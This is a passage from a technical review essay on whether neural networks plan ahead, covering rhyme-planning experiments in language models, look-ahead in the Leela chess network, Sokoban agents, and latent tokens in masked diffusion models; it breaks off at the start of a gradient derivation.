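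The method is steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs. To turn an "-ick" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme, the researchers collected first lines of each kind, recorded the hidden state at the end of every line and computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for "-ain" lines − average state for "-ick" lines)

They added this vector at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and chose the layer and position where it worked best. Each of the ten rhyme families had 85 lines for computing the averages and 20 for testing, and the model completed each test line 50 times.

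Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering towards "-ain" changed the favored ending after "enduring" to "sun and rain". The words "sun and" make "rain" a natural ending. If steering had changed only the last word, the line would have ended in something like "every rain".

To measure this kind of preparation, *What's the plan?* deletes the first line and the final word, then has the model supply a final word again. The remaining text doesn't indicate that the line belongs to a poem or what it should rhyme with. If the model still produces a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, the remaining words of the line must make that rhyme more likely. This happened in all 23 models, which came from four families and had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Lines written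 under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. On this basis, the paper calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion parameters.

The topic of the first line could explain part of the result. First lines that end in "-ight" are often about light or night, and a second line on the same topic would tend towards those words whether or not the model was aiming for a rhyme. The steered lines partly address this, because the first line stays on its old topic while the ending changes. However, the steering vector is an average over words such as "light" and "night", so it probably contains some of their meaning as well as their sound.

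Evidence that these models plan for a particular word, as Haiku seemed to do with "rabbit", is much weaker. The researchers added a vector at the line break to try to steer a line towards "light" rather than "night", which rhymes with it. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They tested only one first line. In these models, steering may mostly change the sound that the line has to end on.

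### Choosing the article before the noun

Choosing between "a" and "an" in English is a much shorter planning problem than writing a couplet. A speaker who says "an" has usually already chosen a noun that begins with a vowel. *What's the plan?* includes questions with answers such as "an elephant" and "a whale". In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question changed the article as well as the noun.

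In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a representation that makes the model produce a later word (forward planning) and a context that suits that word (backward planning). They argue that being able to read a future word from hidden states is not enough, since a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". That is forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

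Researchers gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". About three quarters of the 458 descriptions required "a". Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

Researchers looked inside the models with transcoders, separate networks that reproduce the output of part of each layer using a small number of active features. Before writing the article, the larger models often had active features for "accountant", which activated other features that promoted "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect for nouns that take "a", perhaps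 because the models write "a" by default. Boosting random features did not help.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether boosting the "accountant" features raises "an" directly, because the "accountant" direction resembles the output direction for "an". They held all the other features fixed, which left the "accountant" features only their direct effect on the output. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the features did harm as often as it helped. Most of their influence must therefore pass through other features, such as the ones that promote "an".

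Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit that takes up two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found the same mechanism in sentences about counting animals, where the model has to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number, and "is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase. Small models often worked out the right number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction without using the result to choose the verb.

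*What's the plan?* reports a similar test on Gemma3 27B that also addresses the worry about the comma in the sorting function. When researchers asked about seven keys, four of which were lost, steering the model towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. The verb alone might have led to the number, so the researchers also typed "is" themselves, without steering, and the model never answered "1". The steering vector must therefore have carried something about the number as well as the verb. This prompt was unusually responsive, though, and across the whole set of questions steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

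Hanna and Ameisen got a different result when they tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 on couplets. They changed the features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, and the model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. The words before the rhyme changed too. To test whether these changes made the new rhyme more likely, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one and had the steered model finish each. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either, so the new line did not seem to prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original did.

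They also found that the model writes most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end, features that mark an approaching line ending activate and make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the rhyme sound. In a minority of couplets, features for a specific word such as "night" activated a little earlier, in time to set up a phrase like "in the night". The researchers describe these as candidates for local planning, which covers a short phrase rather than a whole line.

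### Where the rhyme information sits

Haiku seemed to choose its rhyme at the line break, while Qwen-3 retrieves it from the first line. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares these two positions across models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. It defines a position as containing a planning-compatible representation if a probe can read the coming rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. A position is a causally active planning site if replacing its hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme changes the output to that rhyme.

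As a control, they first trained linear probes on passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, to predict tokens at various distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme word was also about eight tokens past the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better. Hidden states therefore do not ordinarily contain this much information about distant words.

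The control does not show that the model has chosen a word. In general text, the visible text reveals little about the token eight places ahead, whereas a line ending in "fright" already determines the rhyme sound. A probe could predict "night" by reading "fright" from the hidden state, having learned from its training couplets that the two words are often paired. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break may accumulate information about the rhyme word through attention without the model using it later.

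In Gemma-3, the advantage of probes at the line break over probes at the first word of the second line grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest model of each family. If decodability were enough, the largest model in each of the three families would count as planning at the line break.

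Ma and Rui got a different result with activation patching. They used pairs of first lines that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They patched activations from one run into the other and counted how often the model switched rhymes, for example by ending the second line with "appear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth, with a peak success rate of 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). In every other model, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, although patching the last word worked in nearly all of them.

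In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network, and later words depend on the copy there. Ma and Rui traced the move to attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each weight positions separately. Patching single heads had no measurable effect. They then selected the five heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word, all in layers 28 and 30, and isolated the route from the last word through these heads to the line break. Changing only this route switched the rhyme in 57% of runs, about 90% of the peak rate, while using random sets of heads had no effect.

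These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and success at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. But a second method supports the main finding. With steering vectors built from 100 lines per rhyme family, steering at the line break in Gemma-3-27B had success rates of 85% to 95%, while the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models again responded only to steering at the last word.

### Why the verdicts differ

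The four studies appear to contradict one another, but most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study did with couplets. One reports that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters up, another that a 2-billion-parameter model improvises its couplet, a third that Qwen-3 has forward planning without backward planning, and a fourth that only one of the models tested has a planning site at the line break.

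| Study | Where it intervenes | What has to change | What counts as failing to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Any earlier position with a feature for the exact goal word | The next word, a word in between and the goal word | Features for the goal word matter only just before the model writes it |
| *What’s the plan?* | The last word of the first line or the line break, whichever works better | The rhyme family and the words leading up to it | Steering has no effect, or the line leads to the rhyme no more often than chance |
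| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line | The rhyme, and how well the new line suits it | The new line suits the new rhyme no better than the old line did |
| Ma and Rui | The last word and the line break, separately | The rhyme | Only the last word has an effect |

Ma and Rui's findings largely agree with those of *What's the plan?*. Both found that changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in most models, and both found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. *What's the plan?* also found a strong line-break effect in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. But *What's the plan?* counts the effect at the last word as evidence of a planned rhyme, whereas Ma and Rui describe it as the model conditioning on a word in the prompt.

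Unlike the others, Nainani and colleagues test for a goal by looking for a feature that encodes a specific later word. A feature for the sound "-it" would not normally pass, even if it shaped the whole line, and Gemma-2-2B did have features for such sounds when it wrote "habit". In *What's the plan?*, a representation of the rhyme family is enough. The same behavior from a small model could therefore count as improvising by the stricter standard and planning by the looser one.

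The conflict over backward planning is harder to resolve, because *What's the plan?* found it in Qwen3 models and Hanna and Ameisen mostly did not. In *What's the plan?*, the model no longer sees the first line when it supplies the last word, so the test can detect even weak preparation in the second line. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme. Because the model could already get the rhyme from there, a slightly better lead-up may make little difference, and their test could miss weak backward planning. In the *What's the plan?* test, a shared topic could produce the same result as backward planning. Running both tests on the same Qwen3 couplets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

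### A plan or only a constraint

Someone writing a second line to rhyme with "grab it" could write whatever comes naturally and look for a rhyme only at the end. The first line would then constrain the ending of the second line but not influence the words before it. Changing "grab it" to "the night" would still change the rhyme.

This is a problem for any experiment that intervenes on the last word of the first line. In an early layer, replacing the hidden state at "fright" with the one from "fear" is close to editing the prompt, because later positions get information about the word mainly from that state. A model that improvised throughout would be just as likely to rhyme with the new word. The change in rhyme therefore shows only that the model uses the first line, which its ability to rhyme already suggests.

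The five heads in Gemma-3-27B might copy the sound of "fright" to the line break without choosing a word that rhymes with it, so moving the information there does not show whether the model is planning either. Ma and Rui also patched the output of the feed-forward layers at the line break, and the rhyme never changed. A model might be expected to turn a sound into candidate words in those layers, so the result fits copying better than choosing. But the "light" and "night" experiment had its larger effect in this same model, so the line break may contain something more specific than a sound.

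On this account, a constraint becomes a plan when it changes earlier words in a way that makes the constraint easier to satisfy. A model that writes "sun and" because the line has to end in "-ain" is working towards a goal, even if it has not yet selected "rain". Gemma2 9B seems to do this over short distances. *What's the plan?* found two attention heads in it that account for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the choice of words only near the end of the second line. Haiku's "like" is a similar case with a more specific goal. In most of the Qwen-3 couplets, the model seems instead to apply the constraint late.

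Even a change in the earlier words can be misleading evidence of planning, since a first line about pain may lead to a second line about rain because of its mood. Ma and Rui's pairs help separate mood from rhyme because "fright" and "fear", or "bliss" and "joy", mean nearly the same thing but need different rhymes. However, their prompts already included the first few words of the second line, and they scored only the rhyme. None of the four studies combined such pairs with a test of whether the second line's earlier words lead to the new rhyme once the first line is removed. If they did, mood would be a poor explanation, and the model would have been choosing those words to fit the coming rhyme.

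## Planning as a search among alternatives

A stricter account of planning, from classical planning and reinforcement learning, requires a planner to represent possible courses of action, predict where each leads, and choose among them based on the outcomes. A model can write "sun and" to reach a rhyme in "-ain" without considering any other ending, and on this account that would not be planning.

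In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, planning has usually meant using an explicit model of the environment. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, uses one to explore a tree of possible moves before it picks one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that also covers networks without such a model. It defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and those plans influence how it acts.

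The experiment on Haiku meets only part of this definition. The model represented both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, but the experiment doesn't show that it predicted how the line would turn out with each word and chose "rabbit" because it made a better line. The two words may have competed for probability. Consequences are easier to study in games, where the rules determine what can follow from each move.

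### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network to propose moves and a tree search to explore what would follow from them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) left out the tree search and asked whether the network looks ahead in the single forward pass it needs to propose a move.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and one position for each of the 64 squares. Its attention is bidirectional, so every position can attend to every other, as in LLaDA. But the input shows only where the pieces stand now, and the network outputs probabilities only for the immediate move, so a trace of a later move cannot be copied from the input. This makes the study the closest precedent for testing a diffusion model in state A, before it has committed any words.

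In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's pawn has to capture it. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count the knight move, the capture and the rook move as the first, second and third moves. The knight move loses a piece for nothing unless the rook move follows.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the position, such as an extra pawn, that stopped Leela from choosing the winning move but had little effect on the smaller network. Such a change should mostly not affect a shallow rule of thumb. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations with those from the altered position, one square and layer at a time.

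Patching the square where the third move lands in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also had large effects, as expected. Among the remaining 61 squares, even the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the example, information at h4 therefore affects the decision to move to g6.

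One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting all 4,095 other weights in the head to zero had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. In puzzles that continue past the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from reading the square it lands on. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what a piece could do after a future move, which is some evidence that it predicts consequences.

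Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that receives the first move's landing square and predicts the third move's landing square from the hidden states. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. The low score on the random copy shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzle from the raw board. But the random copy also lacks useful features of the current position, such as which pieces are under attack, and a probe might infer the third move from those. The patching results are stronger evidence because they show that information at the later move's square affects the network's choice.

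The same probe would give weaker evidence of planning in a diffusion model. Leela is trained to match the moves that a tree search favors and to predict the game's result, so it presumably represents the third move because doing so helps with those tasks. LLaDA is trained directly to predict the token at every masked position, so a guess at "rabbit" would be present at the seventh position even if it had no effect on "His". Patching could still test for that effect.

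### Comparing two lines of play

Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 positions where two first moves were roughly equally good and Leela split its probability about evenly between them. Patching the square where the third move of one line lands often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network rejects a move because its continuation looks worse.

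The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. The two lines may therefore not interact until the network converts its scores into probabilities. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 seemed to move information within each line separately. That still arguably fits the search account, since a program can evaluate its options independently and pick the one with the highest score.

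Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit of what the network could represent. The effects depended heavily on the pattern of squares and were strongest when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight puzzle. The head in layer 12 seemed to respond to this pattern whether it occurred at the start of the line or later.

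A general look-ahead procedure might work this way, but so might a large store of tactical patterns that each span several moves. If the network recognizes "knight sacrifice, pawn captures, rook mates" as a single pattern, damaging the information at h4 would disrupt that recognition even if the network never worked through the moves. Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on positions absent from its training data or on chess with slightly different rules.

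### When the network drops the winning move

A network can look ahead successfully and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the hidden states of each layer of Leela into move probabilities and found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. They repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and got similar results, with somewhat smaller causal effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

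Most of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favored safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same intervention produced 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

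The network has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates for the positions after the correct move and after the move the network had chosen. The estimate was higher for the correct move in 97% of cases, so trying both moves on the board and comparing the estimates would nearly always have led to the right choice. The network represented the winning line in its forward pass, but it did not choose its move by comparing the resulting positions.

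These puzzles are awkward cases for Bush and colleagues' definition. Damaging the winning line made the correct move even less likely, so the line still had some influence, but a general preference for safety was stronger. Anyone who examined only the output would miss this look-ahead, and finding it would not be enough to predict the move.

### Plans that form over several steps

Bush and colleagues studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Their agent learned by reinforcement learning and had no explicit model of the game. Its network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a hidden state and updates it repeatedly. It makes three updates, called ticks, before each move.

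The hidden state has the same 8-by-8 layout as the board. For each square, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Probes that used only the hidden state at a square did much better than probes that used the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

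The routes developed over several ticks, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some examples, the network first represented an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behavior improved over those ticks, as they should if the agent was refining a plan.

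To test whether the plans affect behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the hidden state along the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for that route's first step. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | Same, with random directions | Agent pushes a box the long route | Same, with random directions |
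|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the agent follows the plan in its hidden state, but weaker evidence that it evaluates plans, because the intervention changes the plan directly instead of giving the agent a reason to change it. The paper's evidence for evaluation comes mainly from examples of the agent revising a route.

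Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe a mechanism for such revisions in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Parts of its hidden state store routes as the direction in which a box will move from each square. Learned weights extend these routes forward from boxes and backward from goals. Because these weights encode how each action changes a position, they form part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the route, erasing its last few steps and letting another route emerge. The network therefore seems to drop a route because of where it leads, which is a simple form of evaluation.

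Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network has a representation that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. They also found that the network sometimes moves in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training rewards this behavior.

A standard diffusion model discards its hidden states after each step, but it could still revise its guesses from one layer to the next. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a Sokoban network without recurrence also plans, so planning may not require memory between steps. However, the diffusion model cannot erase a word it has committed to and try an alternative.

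### Paths a language model doesn't take

*Internal Planning in Language Models* looks for similar signs in causal language models. It examines whether the models are forward-looking, meaning that early computation helps produce later outputs, and branch-aware, meaning that they keep several possible continuations available before selecting one.

The researchers trained small models and collected their hidden states from before they began an answer. A separate network compressed each collection of states into one of a limited number of codes, from which it had to reconstruct the states as well as it could. Other networks did the same for the states at later tokens and for whole paths. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between pairs of codes:

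I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))], with the sum over all pairs of codes

This value is zero if knowing one code gives no information about the other. Unlike a probe, the method does not train a classifier to predict the later text. The result still depends on what the codes preserve, so the researchers compare values only within the same experiment.

The horizon was shorter in the grammar task, where the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, the model received a shuffled list of connections between numbered points and had to find a route from point 1 to point 2. For routes with two intermediate points, the early states shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate point than with that of the first. *Internal Planning in Language Models* suggests that the model may work backward from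 the goal.

The tasks also differ in how predictable later tokens are, even for a perfect predictor. The grammar allows many random continuations, so the text ten tokens ahead may depend on choices the model hasn't made yet. In path finding, the connections in the prompt leave only two correct answers. The longer horizon may therefore partly reflect this difference in predictability, as well as how much the model plans.

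The test for alternatives has a better control. Each graph contained two correct paths of equal length, such as 1–9–5–2 and 1–3–7–2, and a decoy path that started at 1 but never reached 2. When the model answered with one correct path, the researchers compared how much information its early states shared with the other correct path and with the decoy.

| Task | Training | Information about the other correct path, relative to the decoy | Accuracy |
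|---|---|---|---|
| Two points in between | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Two points in between | Several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% |
| Four points in between | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Four points in between | Several tokens ahead | 1.82 | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1, so the models retained more information about the correct path they didn't take than about the decoy. The prompt lists the connections of all three paths, so visibility alone can't explain the difference. A study of a diffusion model could also use a decoy to separate what the model has computed from what is visible on the canvas.

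The result doesn't show that the model compared the two correct paths. They are equally long and both reach the goal, so there is no reason to prefer either. A model could mark every point on a route to 2 and then follow the first marked route it found. The model needs some information about where the paths lead to distinguish the correct ones from the decoy, but without an intervention we don't know whether that information affects the answer. One could replace the states that represent the connection from 5 to 2 with states from a run in which that connection is missing, and see whether the model's first step changes from 9 to 3.

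### Is search too strict a standard?

If planning requires a search, some effective ways of reaching a distant goal may not count as planning. An experienced chess player may recognize a standard checkmate and play the first move without considering any others. The previous account would count this as planning, because the player chooses each move to reach a goal several moves away. A network could similarly learn a routine that nearly always works. Training would have eliminated the worse alternatives, so the network would have nothing to compare when it acts.

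A defender of the search account can accept this and say that the routine comes from learning, not planning. Bush and colleagues limit their definition to planning at the time of a decision. The difference should matter in unfamiliar situations, where a fixed routine may fail and a search could find another way. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent forming plans in types of levels it had not trained on, some with extra boxes and targets and others where walls appeared or disappeared.

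Explicit search and learned responses are often mixed in practice. Leela's full program, for example, uses its network's immediate ratings of moves to choose which ones its tree search explores. It may make more sense to ask how much a particular choice depends on evaluating alternatives than to sort whole models into planners and non-planners.

It is also less clear what a language model would be evaluating. A chess line wins, loses or draws, but a model trained only to predict text has no separate score for a good couplet. It could judge an ending by how likely the lines leading to it are. For a diffusion model in state A, an ideal prediction for the last word already takes this into account:

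p(rabbit at position 7 | prompt) = Σ p(six earlier words, rabbit | prompt), with the sum over all possible choices of those six words

An ending that many plausible lines lead to therefore gets a high probability, as it would in a thorough search. But the network may have learned to estimate the total directly, without representing any of those lines. If it gives "rabbit" 55% and "habit" 45%, we can't tell from those numbers whether it compared the two words. An experiment like Cruz's would give stronger evidence. In Cruz's experiment, weakening the model's representation of "starving" at the sixth position made the model favor "habit" at the seventh.

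## Planning as joint prediction of every masked position

On a fourth account, planning in a diffusion model means predicting all the missing words together, with each prediction drawing on the others. In state A, for example, when the whole second line is still masked, the model's prediction of "rabbit" in the seventh position can affect its prediction of "His" in the first.

The best case for this account comes from He and colleagues, who ask why diffusion models do well on puzzles that causal models of similar size often fail. They credit much of the advantage to latent tokens, the masked positions that the model predicts in a step but doesn't commit. A masked position counts as a latent token only if the committed position can use information from it.

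### How the other blanks could help

Suppose two empty cells in a Sudoku row have to hold 3 and 7, and the column of the second cell already contains a 7. The second cell must then be 3, so the first must be 7. If masked positions can attend to each other, the network can compute the 3 at the second position in an early layer and use it at the first position in a later layer. Otherwise, it has to compute both values at the first position to fill that cell.

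The same reasoning applies to the couplet. The ideal probability of "His" depends on how the line might end:

p(His at 1 | prompt) = Σ p(w at 7 | prompt) × p(His at 1 | prompt, w at 7), with the sum over possible last words w

A network could estimate this by computing likely endings at the seventh position and weighing them at the first. He and colleagues compare latent tokens to a chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning because going straight from question to answer is too hard. A latent token could provide a similar intermediate step without fixing one ending.

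"Joint prediction" is a slightly misleading name, because only the computation is joint. *Stop Training for the Worst* (2026) describes training as teaching a masked diffusion model a separate probability distribution for each masked position, given the visible tokens. The loss doesn't require the predictions to fit together, so endings like "starving habit" can occur.

### Blocking attention between masked positions

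To test whether latent tokens matter, He and colleagues compared three attention patterns.

| Model | What a masked position attends to | Latent tokens available |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | All visible tokens and all masked positions | Every other masked position |
| Semi-independent | Visible tokens and itself | None |
| Semi-causal | Visible tokens, itself and the masked positions placed before it in the input | As many as the experimenter places before it |

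In the two restricted models, visible tokens attend only to each other. Otherwise, a masked position could get information about another masked position indirectly, through a visible token that had attended to it.

The models were small, with between 6 and 22 million parameters, and were trained on Sudoku, Zebra puzzles and Countdown. In a Zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. In Countdown, the solver combines five numbers through a series of arithmetic operations to reach a target. The models filled in one token per step, either choosing the position with the most confident prediction among eight candidates or going through the positions in random order.

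| Task | Standard, by confidence | Semi-independent, by confidence | Standard, random order | Semi-independent, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80.2% | 68.1% | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| Zebra | 96.9% | 71.5% | 26.6% | 14.3% |
| Countdown | 27.3% | 18.4% | 17.9% | 9.4% |

The standard model did better in every comparison, though the semi-independent model processed only 50% to 60% as many tokens. The order of filling had a larger effect on Sudoku and Zebra, but attention between masked positions helped with either order.

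The gap may look larger than the difference in prediction, because a Sudoku solution counts only if every cell is right. If a puzzle has fifty empty cells and errors are independent, a model that gets 99.5% of cells right solves about 78% of puzzles, and one that gets 99.2% right solves about 67%. A difference of 0.3 percentage points in per-cell accuracy would be enough to produce a gap like the one in the table.

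The comparison is less controlled on ordinary text. He and colleagues cite results for a model much like the semi-causal one, used without latent tokens. Its generative perplexity was 48.86, compared with 36.48 for a standard diffusion model. This metric measures how improbable the output is under another language model, so lower is better. However, the restricted model also had causal attention among its visible tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

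### Changing the number of latent tokens

The semi-causal model allows a better test because experimenters can vary the number of latent tokens without retraining. Each token carries a label for its place in the text, so they can rearrange the input without changing the line. Placing five other masked positions before the target gives the target five latent tokens.

Accuracy rose with the number of latent tokens in most settings, and perplexity on ordinary text fell from about 48 to 40. Since the parameters stay the same, the improvement must come from what the extra positions compute when the model runs, rather than from one model having learned more than another during training.

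The one exception was a model trained directly on Sudoku puzzles, which gained little from extra latent tokens. A model trained to generate complete boards gained clearly from them when solving the same puzzles. He et al. suspect that the training data explains the difference but leave the question open.

They also chose the latent tokens without regard to their content, so the results don't show which ones help. In the couplet, one could give the first position only the seventh as a latent token, then only the third. If the account is right about rhyme, the seventh should change the prediction at the first position more than the third does.

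Extra masked positions can also hurt performance. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tested the idea that appending masks to LLaDA's input might help it reason over the whole text. Performance fell steadily as the number of masks grew, although Dream was more robust. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the masked positions represent. A latent token in a Sudoku puzzle represents a cell whose value constrains other cells, whereas masks added to the end of a prompt may not represent anything the answer depends on.

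Masked positions could also help without predicting anything useful about their own words. *DPad* (2025), a method for making diffusion models faster, describes the masked positions after the current block as a scratchpad. In one layer they gather information from the prompt and the current block, and in the next layer the current block can retrieve it. If so, the seventh position might help the first by storing a summary of "grab it" rather than a guess at "rabbit".

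### Extra capacity or extra supervision

A latent token lets the network do more computation, but training also teaches it to predict a particular word. To separate these two effects, He and colleagues switched to models that write from left to right.

The model is a standard causal model modified to accept a row of masked positions after the text written so far. It attends in both directions and learns to predict all the masked tokens, but it keeps only the prediction for the next token and discards the rest. This method uses multi-token prediction to provide latent tokens.

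| Model | Generating Sudoku boards | Sudoku puzzles | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard causal model | 27.4% | 5.5% | 54.7% | 2.6% |
| Left to right with multi-token prediction | 78.3% | 53.6% | 68.8% | 8.6% |
| Diffusion, random order | 40.5% | 12.1% | 26.6% | 17.9% |
| Diffusion, by confidence | 86.4% | 80.2% | 96.9% | 27.3% |

Multi-token prediction improved the left-to-right model on all four tasks and put it ahead of random-order diffusion on three. So a model doesn't seem to need a flexible writing order to prepare for later text. But the modified model no longer uses causal attention, so the gain doesn't come from the new training objective alone.

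Another experiment held the architecture fixed and gave the left-to-right model a window of masked positions on 36-by-36 Sudoku boards. One version learned to predict every token in the window. The other learned to predict only the next token, so it had the extra capacity without the extra supervision. As the window grew, the first version improved and came close to a diffusion model at 128 positions, while the second got worse. The standard causal model still beat the first version when the window held only eight positions, which He and colleagues attribute to the causal model training on every position in parallel.

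In the second version, the extra positions have no loss of their own, but the next-token loss could still train them through attention. He and colleagues write that these positions receive no gradient signal. If this means only that the positions have no loss of their own, the experiment is close to the reverse of myopic training, because they are trained to help another position but not to predict their own tokens. In that case, training them to help another position wasn't enough to make the latent tokens useful. If He and colleagues blocked the gradient entirely, the result shows only that untrained positions don't help.

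Either way, the first version also learns from many predictions per example instead of one. Some of its advantage may come from better training of the shared parameters, even if no position uses another's guess. The semi-causal results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, but they come from diffusion models on different tasks.

### Preparation or by-product?

Suppose the seventh position represents "rabbit" and this helps the model predict "His". This looks more like breadcrumbs than pre-caching. Pre-caching would mean that training put the representation there because it helps other positions. But the seventh position is itself masked, and training rewards the model for predicting the word there, so the representation would exist even if no other position used it.

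The comparison with breadcrumbs isn't exact, because in a causal model they run from an earlier word to a later one. Here, a guess about the last word helps the model predict the first. That could still be planning under the account that requires a goal to shape the words before it.

The comparison by He and colleagues can't show whether latent tokens are more than a by-product. Blocking attention removes both the incentive for one masked position to help another and any help it would have given anyway. The closest equivalent in Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments is the model with no access to past states, not the myopic one. Myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of attending to earlier positions, and most of the 12-point Sudoku gap between the two diffusion models might also remain under myopic training.

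Latent tokens provide results that the network would otherwise have to compute at the first position, but they add no new information about the text. Masked positions start out identical except for their place, so a large enough network could compute the ideal prediction for "His" from the visible tokens and their positions alone.

### The gradient with attention in both directions

A myopia gap for diffusion models would need a new version of Wu and colleagues' double sum. The derivation below is new, and no one has tested it on a trained model.

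Take one training example in which the model sees a partly masked text. As in the causal case, treat each position as if it had its own copy of the parameters, θₖ at position k, and write ℓᵢ for the loss at masked position i. Because attention runs in both directions, ℓᵢ can depend on the copies at all positions. Setting the copies equal again gives

∇ℓ = (1/t) × Σₖ Σᵢ ∇θₖ ℓᵢ, with k running over all positions and i over the masked ones

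The terms fall into three groups:

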